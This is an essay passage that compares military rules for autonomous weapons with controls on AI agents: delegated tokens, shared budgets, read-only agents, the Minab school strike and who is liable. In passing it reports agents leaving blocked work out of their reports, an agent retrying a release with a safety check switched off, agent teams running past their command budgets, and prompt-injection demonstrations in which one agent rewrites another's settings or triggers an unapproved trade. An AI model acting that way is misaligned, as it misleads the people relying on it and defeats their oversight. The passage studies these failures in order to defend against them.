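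The invented catch rates are also high compared with the 17 and 5 percent from Anthropic's experiment. At those rates, the reviewer would miss 0.92 irreversible harmful actions a day when asked about everything and 0.83 when asked about ten. Asking less often is therefore not enough. People also have to look more closely at the remaining requests, and a barrier has to protect anything the firm cannot risk losing.

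Some evidence suggests that people look more closely at requests that need closer review. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A user may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different design, but still has to read it. Plan review also comes at the best time, before any work is half done.

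Some users already choose their questions in this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who uses auto mode for all of his coding but reviews each action himself when the agent's work affects other teams. The company picked this customer for a marketing article, so he may not be typical. His rule is still sensible, because colleagues would have to deal with a mistake in their code, while he would lose an afternoon to one in his own.

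### Reporting what went wrong

A machine that stops without telling anyone can do as much harm as one that carries on. The Defense Ethics Committee counts reporting among the essential duties of command, which makes the commander responsible for it rather than the weapon. But a commander can hardly report that a weapon broke off an attack if the weapon kept no record of it. The Committee also wants experience with these weapons to be shared with other units and the responsible technical and legal authorities, so that a problem in one unit becomes known in the others.

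An agent's own summary can be incomplete too. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

An agent's failure to report that it reached a limit is easy to underestimate because the agent hasn't broken the limit. Suppose a finance manager asks for the total the firm owes its suppliers, and the agent can't open one of twelve files. If it adds up the other eleven and presents that as the total, the figure could be 14,000 euros too low. The manager could have found the missing file in a minute, but has no reason to look for it.

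The enforcement point's log only partly solves this, because it records refused actions but not tool errors such as a missing file. The software that runs the agent can record both and attach the list to every final report, whatever the model writes. The list would include many trivial errors the agent had already fixed, so the model's own account is still useful for explaining which ones matter.

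Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). Models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of whether it changes what models do.

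The rule suits most office work, where a failed task wastes a few hours and a workaround can destroy a database. In another case in Anthropic's log, a software release failed a safety check and the agent tried again with the check switched off, which the rule would have forbidden. But an agent that fails a task has to report the failure honestly, or the user may think it succeeded. It also has to leave the system in a usable state. An agent that stopped the price migration after 250,000 records would have obeyed its cap, but its report would need to identify the last record it converted, because otherwise nobody could tell which prices were in cents.

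## Changing the limits and passing authority on

Limits often need to change while work is under way. When the price migration reached its cap at eleven at night, for example, a manager could have raised it, and the shop would have had correct prices by midnight. But limits protect very little if the machine can change them itself or get another machine to do it.

### Who may change a weapon's mission

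The Defense Ethics Committee deals with such changes in five guidelines of its April 2021 opinion:

- **G5**: Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel the mission.
- **G7**: Even in an emergency, the chain of command must explicitly validate any new employment framework.
- **G8**: A partially autonomous weapon may not give another one a mission outside the initial framework unless command has validated it beforehand.
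- **G9**: The conditions for learning during a mission must be clear in advance.
- **G18**: Command may modify a mission, but changing the weapon's general field of employment requires a regulated technical and operational process.

The Committee accepts that a weapon's ability to adapt in an emergency is a tactical advantage, but it worries that the weapon will depart from doctrine. G7 makes no exception for a lost radio link, so a weapon out of contact must keep its old framework. A commander can prepare for this by validating several frameworks before launch, along with the conditions for switching between them.

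G8 allows one drone to give another a mission without approval, as long as the mission stays inside the framework. A swarm that loses two drones can therefore divide up the listed targets again and still comply.

G9 is the weakest of the five because it doesn't name any conditions. The surrounding text is more specific and suggests doing machine learning offline so that people control the data and the changes. Otherwise a weapon could learn unwanted behavior or gain abilities its crew has not trained to use.

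### Changes that reopen the US review

The Department of Defense directive (text of January 2023) requires both rounds of senior review again for a modified weapon if any of five things "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Each has a counterpart for the agent that pays invoices:

| What differs | Weapon | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | new target-recognition software | a new version of the model |
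| Intended missions | a defensive gun gets an attacking role | the agent also starts paying staff expenses |
| Intended surroundings | a desert munition goes to a town | the firm connects the agent to a subsidiary's accounts |
| Intended targets | trucks join radars on the target list | the agent may now pay foreign suppliers |
| Expected countermeasures | the enemy is likely to use decoys | fraudsters start hiding instructions in invoices |

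A new model version is the easiest of these to overlook. The permissions stay the same, but the agent may behave differently within them, as OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra did. G18 might not cover such an update, since the agent's field of employment hasn't changed, but the US list does because it includes algorithms.

A full review of every update would be impractical if a supplier changed its model every few weeks. The directive's testing rules offer a compromise. Testers recheck the critical safety features after every change, using automated tools where feasible, but may have to retest the whole system only after some changes. A firm could similarly give the new model last month's invoices, with the transfer tool disconnected, and compare its proposed payments with the old model's. The new model should work under lower caps until someone has examined the differences.

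The directive doesn't define "substantially", and a program manager in a hurry has reason to call a change minor. Because the rule applies to modified weapons, an unchanged weapon that meets new decoys arguably needs no new senior review. A firm's AI agent can also become less safe without being modified, because attackers find better ways to mislead it, so its permissions need a review date.

### Editing permissions, raising a cap and storing notes

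*L3M* (2026) describes software for running agents that extend and improve themselves. The software treats the authority a human has granted as a root that no agent can write to, so agents cannot edit their own permissions.

No agent should be able to change any agent's permissions, whether its own or another's. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a researcher's demonstration in which one coding agent, misled by a hidden instruction, could rewrite the settings of another agent in the same project. The second agent could then rewrite the first agent's settings. The French Committee foresaw a similar problem with weapons.

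Temporary elevation, which grants extra authority for a short time, is the software counterpart of G7. For the stalled migration, the on-call manager might allow 150,000 more changes, only to the price table and only until 23:30. The old cap should then return automatically.

Another agent should not be able to grant this extra authority. *AESP* (2026) proposes a payment system in which every request for review goes to the human at the top, and a parent agent cannot approve a request from an agent below it. This avoids a chain in which one manipulated agent approves the next one's requests, but it requires a human to be available even late at night.

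Stored memory resembles learning during a mission. Suppose an invoice agent keeps notes between sessions and writes, "This supplier's deliveries are always complete." The agent might have based that note on an email from the supplier. The note cannot widen the agent's permissions if the enforcement point never reads it, but it could make the agent less likely to question a doubtful invoice. If the software also uses such notes to decide whether a payment needs approval, the supplier's email could affect that decision too.

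The Committee's preference for offline learning suggests having a person review an agent's new notes before they affect later sessions. If the agent writes hundreds of notes a day, the person could review only those about whom to trust and what to skip.

### How authority shrinks along a chain

An agent often divides a task and gives parts of it to other agents, called sub-agents. Attenuation is the rule that authority passed down a chain of delegation may shrink but never grow. A sub-agent may take an action only if everyone above it in the chain had permission for that action.

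In a demonstration by Red Hat, a software company, a user named Bob may see finance and administration documents, while his agent may see finance and engineering documents. Through the agent, Bob can see only finance documents and public ones. He can open three of the five test documents himself, but only two through the agent.

The same rule works for amounts and times. Suppose a user may pay up to 10,000 euros, the user's agent may pay up to 500 euros before 18:00, and a sub-agent asks for permission to pay 2,000 euros:

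| | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| User | up to 10,000 euros | any time |
| Agent | up to 500 euros | before 18:00 |
| Sub-agent's request | up to 2,000 euros | any time |
| Intersection | up to 500 euros | before 18:00 |

The smallest amount and the earliest deadline apply, so the sub-agent can spend at most 500 euros, and only before 18:00, even though the user could have paid 2,000.

Software can trim the excessive request or refuse it. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) uses the intersection of the requested and available authority, so the sub-agent would receive a limit of 500 euros. *L3M* refuses any request that is too wide. Refusal seems safer here, because a sub-agent that needs 2,000 euros but receives permission for 500 can't do its job and might try four payments of 500 instead.

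Attenuation also allows an agent to pass on everything it has. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, sets a stricter rule that an agent should pass on only the access the subtask requires. A sub-agent that only compares prices shouldn't receive permission to pay.

### What a delegated token carries

A delegated token is a credential that contains these limits. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, describes a format in which an agent can make a narrower token for a sub-agent without contacting the server that issued its own. With the limits above, it would work like this:

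1. A trusted server issues a token for payments of up to 10,000 euros and signs it, so that any later change to the token is detectable.
2. The user's software makes a narrower token for the agent, allowing up to 500 euros before 18:00. The new token includes a digital fingerprint of the one above it.
3. The agent makes a token for the sub-agent in the same way.
4. The sub-agent requests a payment, presents all three tokens and uses its own secret key to sign the request. Someone who steals only the tokens therefore can't use them.
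5. The enforcement point checks the signatures and fingerprints, and checks that no token allows more or lasts longer than the one above it. Then it compares the payment with the last token.

If the agent had written 2,000 euros into the sub-agent's token, the chain would fail at the last step. The fingerprint prevents anyone from attaching the sub-agent's token to a parent token with looser limits.

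The checks take little time. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, found that a similar system added 2.35 milliseconds, less than 0.1 percent of the total time, in a real deployment with several agents. The system also rejected all 600 attempted attacks in a test. This is good evidence that the signatures and limits work as designed, but an agent can still do harm without breaking any of them.

Niyikiza warns that a manipulated agent can narrow a token in a way that suits the attacker. For example, an agent that may pay any of 200 suppliers could give its sub-agent permission to pay only the fraudulent one, and the token would pass every check.

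### Three sub-agents and one budget

Suppose the agent gives three sub-agents a token for 500 euros each. Each token is within the agent's limit, but together they let the sub-agents spend 1,500 euros. Attenuation checks each token only against the one it was derived from, so it does not limit the total.

The total could be even higher if the limit applies to each payment. Niyikiza's tokens restrict the amount in a call but not the number of calls, so a single sub-agent could pay 500 euros repeatedly until 18:00. Asor leaves the system that issues the tokens to limit how many sub-agents an agent may create. Song (2026) raises the same problem with authorizing sub-agents separately, because no single point then limits what the group can do.

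Armies have less trouble with this because ammunition can't be copied. A commander who has six rounds and gives two each to three soldiers has none left, but an agent that makes three tokens still has its own. Permission to attack, however, can be copied. If a framework allows two attacks and one drone passes it on to three others, each of the three could make two attacks and still comply with the framework. G8 would not prevent this unless command had set a limit for the whole group.

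The remedy is a shared budget, and Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested several ways of keeping one. A planner, an executor and a verifier, all running GPT-6 Sol, had 20 command runs between them for one task. Each arrangement ran five times:

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit | Commands used |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Team can see the live count | 4 of 5 | median of 29 |
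| Software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | exactly 20 |
| Separate quotas, 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 | at most 20 |

Seeing the count helped a good deal, but most teams still exceeded the limit. Five runs of one task with one model can't establish how often teams exceed a limit in general. They are still fairly strong evidence that showing teams their usage doesn't replace enforcing the limit, because the teams knew how much they had used and most continued anyway. Enforcement did not reduce average progress on the task.

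In an earlier round of the same study, the software guarding the budget counted entries in an internal ledger, but the limit applied to shell commands. The guard made no difference, and teams ran between 22 and 67 commands against a limit of 20.

Fixed quotas can block a payment that the total budget would cover. With quotas of 200, 200 and 100 euros, no sub-agent can pay a 250-euro invoice, even if nobody has spent anything. A shared ledger avoids this problem, but every sub-agent has to reach it before paying. If the connection fails, sub-agents must either stop or rely on money already reserved for them alone, as Zhu and Wang (2026) show in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*.

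They also show that reserving money in advance isn't enough if the software releases it too early. Suppose a coordinator may make two payments and allots one each to workers A and B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator waits, assumes that A has failed and takes back A's unused payment.
4. The coordinator gives that payment to B, and B makes it.
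5. A's original payment goes through after all.

There are now three payments under an authorization for two, although every step looked reasonable. Zhu and Wang propose keeping the money reserved until there is proof that the payment did not happen, however long that takes. This can leave money unusable for a while, but a firm can usually release it by hand after checking with the bank.

Limits on data also need a shared count. *FactGate* (2026) presents a gateway that tracks which records a whole family of agents has seen. A sub-agent can reread those records without using up the family's limit, but it cannot read new ones once the family has reached that limit. A person must approve each sub-agent's grant, which is much more practical for a task with three sub-agents than for one with 300.

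### Failures in agent chains

*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 incidents in which AI agents overran a budget. The catalog shows that overruns happen, but not how often, since nobody knows how many agents stayed within their budgets.

Much of the other evidence comes from security researchers' demonstrations, not from actual losses. Kolhe describes one in which a financial assistant asked a malicious research agent for market news. The research agent hid an instruction in its answer, and the assistant bought ten shares without the user seeing the order.

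Kolhe, who works on agent security at the identity company Okta, presents this as a failure to narrow permissions along the chain, which seems only partly right. According to the article, the assistant made the trade, and it presumably had permission to do so. A narrower token for the research agent would not have stopped the trade, because attenuation limits the authority passed down a chain but does not restrict the text that comes back up. The assistant's own permissions should have required the user's approval for a trade, whatever the research agent's answer contained.

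The user's intentions can also get lost when one agent delegates to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this the transitive delegation problem. An agent summarizes a task for a sub-agent, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user, so the service can't check whether the user wanted the call. A sub-agent that only has to summarize a document might inherit permission to change it.

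Withdrawing authority is difficult too. Suppose the finance manager cancels the agent's authority at 15:00, while a sub-agent has a token that lasts until 18:00. An enforcement point that checks tokens without contacting a server could accept the sub-agent's payments for three more hours. Asor proposes a list of canceled tokens that enforcement points download from time to time, and recommends that tokens at the end of a chain last only seconds or minutes. Checking with a central server before every payment would stop the sub-agent's payments sooner, but then nobody could pay while the server was down.

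Cancelling authority needs care when several people share a sub-agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that removes one link at a time, so a translation agent that works for two departments keeps its access as long as either still authorizes it.

### Standards still in draft

The most widely used authorization standard on the web is OAuth, which lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. An existing extension can record each agent in a chain, but *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Krishnan and Parecki, 2026) says the record identifies only the agents, not the limits that applied at each step. Services can use the record to trace afterward who asked whom, but it doesn't enforce attenuation by itself. Red Hat's demonstration needs a separate policy program to calculate the intersection.

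The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops OAuth, has started working on this. IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the OAuth group's mandate has explicitly included agents acting for users since June 2026, and that several dozen proposals by individuals now cover parts of the problem. According to IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), a participant in a June meeting complained that there was too much for one person to read.

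The proposals differ in how much they would add to existing standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) mostly proposes applying existing standards to agents. Its authors include employees of Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. Niyikiza and Asor propose new token formats, and Asor hopes to merge the two.

In the United States, NIST accepted comments on its paper by Booth and colleagues until 2 April 2026. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and plans a project to demonstrate identification and authorization for agents.

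A firm that uses agents from several suppliers can't rely on a common format yet. It can still enforce attenuation and a shared budget within its own systems, where it controls the enforcement point. This is harder when a chain of delegation crosses into another company, because each side then depends on the other's checks.

### Widening authority on a good record

Attenuation only ever reduces authority, so a person has to decide when an agent should get more. Many would look at how the agent has done so far. Utah is using this approach for medical prescriptions, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). Since 5 October, an AI from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Oversight loosens in stages:

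| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | reviews decisions afterward |
| After the 500th | checks a weekly sample |

These numbers would not reveal a rare danger. If the AI made a harmful choice for one patient in 1,000, it would have about a 90 percent chance of making none in the first 100 patients and a 61 percent chance of making none in all 500. The approvals are also only informative if the physician examines each case.

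The short list probably protects patients more than the number of reviews does, because a badly chosen skin treatment will usually do less harm than a badly chosen heart drug. The pilot also loosens supervision without widening the AI's authority. Since the AI is doing the same job and the patients should be similar, the first 500 should be a fairly good guide to the next 500. If Nolla Health replaced the model, the count should start again.

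A machine's record in one job is much weaker evidence for giving it a different or larger one. The AI's record with the 500 acne patients would show little about whether it could safely prescribe tablets, which may interact with a patient's other medicines. Similarly, past success does not replace a new review under either the US rule on modified weapons or the French rule on the field of employment.

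Raising an agent's payment limit requires more evidence that it is reliable, even if its job stays the same. Suppose the invoice agent has made 1,000 payments of up to 500 euros without an error. The firm can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 0.3 percent, so the expected loss is at most 1.50 euros per payment if each error costs the full 500. If the firm raises the limit to 5,000 euros, the same error rate could cost 15 euros per payment. To get back to 1.50 euros, the firm would need about 10,000 payments without an error.

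That calculation assumes that large invoices resemble small ones, but they often don't. Large invoices are more likely to involve partial deliveries, negotiated discounts and contracts that the agent has never had to read. They also attract fraudsters, who have little reason to study an agent that can pay only 500 euros. The agent may therefore have built up its good record while nobody was seriously trying to cheat it.

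Narrow limits can also make an agent's record look better than its conduct. If the enforcement point refused 40 improper payments, the list of completed payments would not show them. The firm should therefore review everything the agent proposed, including what the enforcement point refused. An agent that repeatedly tried to exceed a limit of 500 euros should not have that limit raised to 5,000.

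Good conduct inside narrow limits is some evidence of how an agent will behave inside wider ones. An agent that reads amounts correctly and asks when a purchase order is missing will probably do the same with larger invoices. A bad record is stronger evidence, because there is little reason to expect an agent that misreads small invoices to do better with large ones.

The best evidence about whether to widen an agent's authority comes from cases that would need the wider authority. In Utah's first stage, the AI proposes real prescriptions and a physician decides. Similarly, the firm could have the agent prepare payments of up to 5,000 euros for several months, during which the finance manager must approve each one. The firm should also plant some forged invoices among the real ones, since real fraud may be too rare to show whether the agent or the manager would notice it.

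## Machines that only advise, and who answers for the outcome

Some machines only advise, like the AI in the first stage of Utah's prescription pilot. Armed forces use many of them, for example to suggest targets to an analyst. The French opinion of April 2021 and the January 2023 text of the US directive mostly do not cover such machines, even though people can die when someone follows bad advice.

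### What the two texts leave out

| System | French opinion | US directive |
|---|---|---|
| Separate software that suggests targets to people | excluded | excluded, unless it is part of a weapon system |
| Unarmed drone that looks for targets | excluded, because it is not a lethal weapon | excluded |
| Cyber weapon | included if it can kill | excluded |

The Defense Ethics Committee excluded decision-support software because it is "not lethal per se". The software helps people identify and classify objects, but a person then makes the critical decision, such as opening fire. The Committee accepted that the software raises ethical questions and left them for later work.

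The Department of Defense gives no reason for its exclusions. The French reason would also explain why the department left out unarmed drones and separate targeting software, since a person still has to order the attack. That reason does not explain why cyber capabilities are excluded, because a program spreading through a power company's computers can do damage without anyone approving each step.

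The US exclusion also depends on where the software runs. A weapon that points out possible targets to its operator is semi-autonomous, so the directive's rules on testing and clear displays apply. If a separate program at headquarters does the same job, those rules arguably don't apply, although the operator relies on it just as much. The law of war and the department's general principles for AI still apply.

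Both exclusions assume that the person who decides is a real check on the machine.

### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts exceed 170.

The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System. Maven grew out of a Pentagon project founded in 2017, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the data company Palantir became its main industry partner after Google withdrew. Staff plan strikes in this single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

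Maven's part in this strike is less certain. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, but they were describing the whole campaign. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believes a human made the final call, but nobody has published evidence that would settle the matter.

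Early reports also suggested that Anthropic's Claude, which reportedly ran inside Maven at the time, had helped choose the school, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*.

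The Pentagon investigated but had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that investigators found that outdated intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, so its headline, which mentions only the AI system, overstates its own account. Outlook India also reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

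The delay is hard to justify. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the demand for publication on 13 July. Until the Pentagon publishes, outsiders can't check either the reported findings or Palantir's denial.

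### Why a human decision may not have helped

Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. The school stood on land that had been part of a military base, and satellite images showed walls and a separate entrance added since then. Reviewers who saw only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target, and it is unclear whether anyone asked to compare it with newer images.

This is compatible with the later reports about AI. If a database lists a building as military, software can pass the mistake on as a recommendation, and a reviewer who checks the same database will find nothing to contradict it. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. That is sensible, but they also need a reason to suspect an error.

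How many wrong targets reviewers catch depends on the source of their information. The attackers had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1 percent of the records for those targets had been out of date, resulting in 130 wrong targets. Reviewers who compared each record with a recent photograph and caught nine in ten of the errors would let 13 through. Reviewers who only reread the old records would let nearly all 130 through, however conscientious they were.

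Checking 1,000 targets at 20 minutes each would take about 333 hours, or 14 analysts working around the clock for a day. Planners may have checked many of the targets before the war, so the pace of the strikes does not prove that reviewers were rushed. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, says operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence.

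Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. He added that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. A simple feature of this kind could display the date of the newest image beside each target and block the target from the strike list if that image is more than, say, 30 days old.

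Minab therefore weakens the reason for the exclusions. When a human decides, someone can be held responsible, but that person can do little to correct bad advice without independent information, so software that recommends targets needs testing even when a person always decides.

### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, goes further in *Defining Autonomy*. It argues that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, not by what it is made of, so software that combines sensor data, assigns targets to drones and decides when they strike should count as one, even if the drones are simple.

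This argument is strong when software gives the order to fire. If 50 drones attack whatever targets a program assigns them, reviewing each drone's seeker but not the program would make little sense. The French opinion already lists computers and their software among the parts of a weapon system.

CSIS proposes two tests. Its formal definition covers software that can select and engage targets without an operator. But CSIS also says the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". The second test could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers.

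If a person approved each target, Maven would fall under the second test only. Calling it a weapon might change less than one would expect, because the operator selects the targets, so it would probably be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. But the rules on testing, training and clear displays would apply, and could have helped with old data.

The case against requiring senior officials to review advisory software rests partly on the French view that an AI technology is not a weapon in itself. The same image-recognition program can find a missile launcher or a missing hiker. There is also a practical objection. If three senior officials had to review every update to a map program, either the updates would stop or the review would become a formality.

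The Committee finally took up decision support in the French defense ministry's opinion of January 2025, which offers a better solution for software that only advises. The opinion calls for a full legal review whenever a system uses AI for functions such as identification or classification, whatever people call the system. It also calls for commanders to keep the right to decide differently from the machine and, when they have doubts, to verify its results whenever possible. The CSIS definition could then apply to software that can order an attack by itself.

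### What a read-only agent can do

Companies often start with a read-only agent because it seems safe. It can open files and answer questions, but it can't change or send anything or make payments. These permissions prevent many kinds of harm, including database deletions like the one PocketOS suffered, but they don't limit what people do after reading the agent's answers.

Suppose the firm from the earlier sections takes away its invoice agent's transfer tool. The agent now only summarizes invoices for the finance manager, who makes the payments. A forged invoice for 14,000 euros arrives with new bank details, and the agent writes that the supplier has confirmed the change. The manager pays, and the firm loses as much as it would have if the agent had made the transfer itself.

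An adviser can also do harm through what it omits. If a read-only agent ranks 500 job applicants and shows a recruiter only the top 20, the recruiter can reject any of those 20 but will never learn that the agent misread the qualifications of someone it left out. The recruiter makes every hiring decision but has no control over the outcome for the other 480 applicants.

Permissions therefore limit actions, and a firm needs other measures to limit influence:

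- **Separate information.** The payment screen should take the account number from the supplier register, so that the manager sees a conflict with the agent's summary.
- **Samples of what the agent left out.** The recruiter could read 20 random applications from the other 480.
- **Fewer decisions per person.** A manager who receives 300 recommendations a day will mostly agree with them, for the same reasons that tired reviewers approve dangerous commands.
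- **No automatic followers.** If a second agent with a transfer tool acts on the first one's advice, the first is read-only in name only.

The comparison with Maven is fairly close. In both cases, someone with the authority to act relies on a summary, and the best protection is a fact from outside that summary.

### The responsibility gap

A person who follows bad advice still made the decision, but it is harder to say who is to blame when a machine acts by itself. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody is to blame for what some machines do. In his view, people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behavior well enough. A machine that learns while it operates changes its own behavior, so neither its maker nor its user has enough control over it. He concluded that society must either give up such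 machines or accept harm for which nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007):

1. A war can be just only if people can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not to blame for choices they could not predict, especially if they warned the army about the risk.
3. The commander is not to blame for a target that the machine chose and that the commander could not have foreseen.
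4. Blaming the machine is pointless because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

Sparrow had in mind weapons much more independent than a munition that follows fixed rules. But the argument partly applies to current AI agents, because it depends on unpredictability. Although most of these agents do not learn during a task, their developers still can't predict each step.

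The most common reply is that people can be to blame for a risk without foreseeing the exact harm. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a park is at fault even though they can't predict whom it will bite. A commander who sends a munition with a known error rate over a crowded town is in much the same position. This is a good answer to steps 2 and 3 when somebody was careless, but not when everyone took reasonable care and the machine still made a rare mistake.

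Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that such cases can occur. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), they argue that the important question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that regulators should set how reliable it must be. Engineers who miss the standard are to blame. If a weapon meets it and still kills the wrong person, there may be nobody to blame, as when an extraordinary storm destroys a well-built bridge. Their argument seems right, but it depends on the standard being strict, and the US directive gives no public figure for acceptable risk.

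France rejects the idea of a responsibility gap. In principle P2, its Defense Ethics Committee requires human responsibility "in all circumstances" and holds that it "must not be breached". This commitment does not answer Matthias, who would ask whether it is fair to the person who ends up responsible.

The Committee's practical advice is more convincing. The Committee lists what investigators would need to find out if a weapon like the Phalanx gun destroyed a friendly aircraft, such as who decided to use the gun in that setting and whether anyone had documented the risk. These questions concern missing evidence, and investigators can answer most of them if people kept records. The Committee therefore wants the armed forces to map everyone's responsibilities in advance, without trying to predict what a court would decide.

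### Harm inside and outside the limits

Commanders are responsible for the tasks they assign to a weapon, which suggests that whoever sets a machine's limits answers for what it does. Some cases from earlier sections show how far this rule holds.

| Case | Inside the limits? | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| A munition attacks the right type of radar in its box and kills refugees who have stopped beside it | yes | the commander, if a shorter mission or a newer image would have prevented it |
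| The invoice agent pays for 30 chairs when 20 arrived | yes | the firm bears the loss, and the clerk who signed without counting is at fault |
| A munition leaves its box because its navigation failed | no | the engineers and testers, and the commander if the area was known for jamming |
| A coding agent finds a stray token and deletes a live database | no | the firm that left the token there, the host that gave it too much power, and perhaps the model's developer |

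The rule works well for harm inside the limits. Someone who sets the limits at a province and a month accepts more risk, and has more to answer for, than someone who sets them at a valley and an hour. The rule also encourages people to set narrow limits, provided that vague ones count against them. Otherwise a manager could write "be careful with payments" and later complain that the agent had exceeded its instructions.

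The rule is less complete for harm outside the limits. The person who set the limits still has to explain why they relied on an instruction when software could have blocked the action. But if that person bought a barrier that didn't work as advertised, the supplier should answer for it.

Always looking for the nearest human to blame risks holding an operator responsible for a complex system's failure when they had little control over it, a pattern Madeleine Clare Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). At Minab, that could be an analyst who approved a target from an old record. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the failure to take precautions was so apparent that the targeting staff could hardly deny having accepted the risk. If Semafor's sources are right about what reviewers saw, this may be unfair to some of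 them. The argument is much stronger against the people who decided which images reviewers would get, because the new walls were visible to anyone who looked.

### Who is liable under current law

Criminal law leaves the widest gap in accountability. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, most war crimes require intent and knowledge, so an honest mistake usually isn't a war crime. Commanders can be guilty if they should have known about their forces' crimes, but this rule doesn't cover a machine's actions because a machine can't commit a crime. EconoTimes reported that a UN mission found grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. Victims would struggle to win compensation in American courts, which generally protect the government and its contractors from claims over combat.

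Civil liability for harm involving software is easier to establish because it often requires only carelessness, and sometimes no fault at all. AI agents are not agents in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. This is similar to the French view that a weapon is a thing.

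The organization that deploys the software is usually the first to answer for the outcome. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his trip. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The decision binds no other court, but because the chatbot had only given advice, the reasoning would fit most read-only agents.

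Developers can be liable as well. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a discrimination claim proceed against a company whose software screens job applicants for employers. The judge had not decided whether any discrimination took place. A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so part of Matthias's gap remains.

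The European Union's 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product and is due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product will not have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive covers individuals' injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not a company's purely financial losses. The firm that overpaid for chairs would have to rely on its contract with the AI supplier, and suppliers' standard terms often cap what they owe.

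Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that, since programs have no intentions, courts should ask whether the people and companies behind them met an objective standard such as reasonable care. For a deployer, reasonable care could well include setting the limits discussed in earlier sections. A firm that could have withheld permission to delete live data, and had no reason to grant it, will struggle to show that it was careful.

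### What logs can prove

Answering these questions often depends on records. Suppose the enforcement point logs each payment's time, account and amount, along with the rule that allowed it and the person who approved it. After a wrongful payment, the log can show whether the payment was within the limits and who had set them, which separates the finance department's mistakes from the supplier's.

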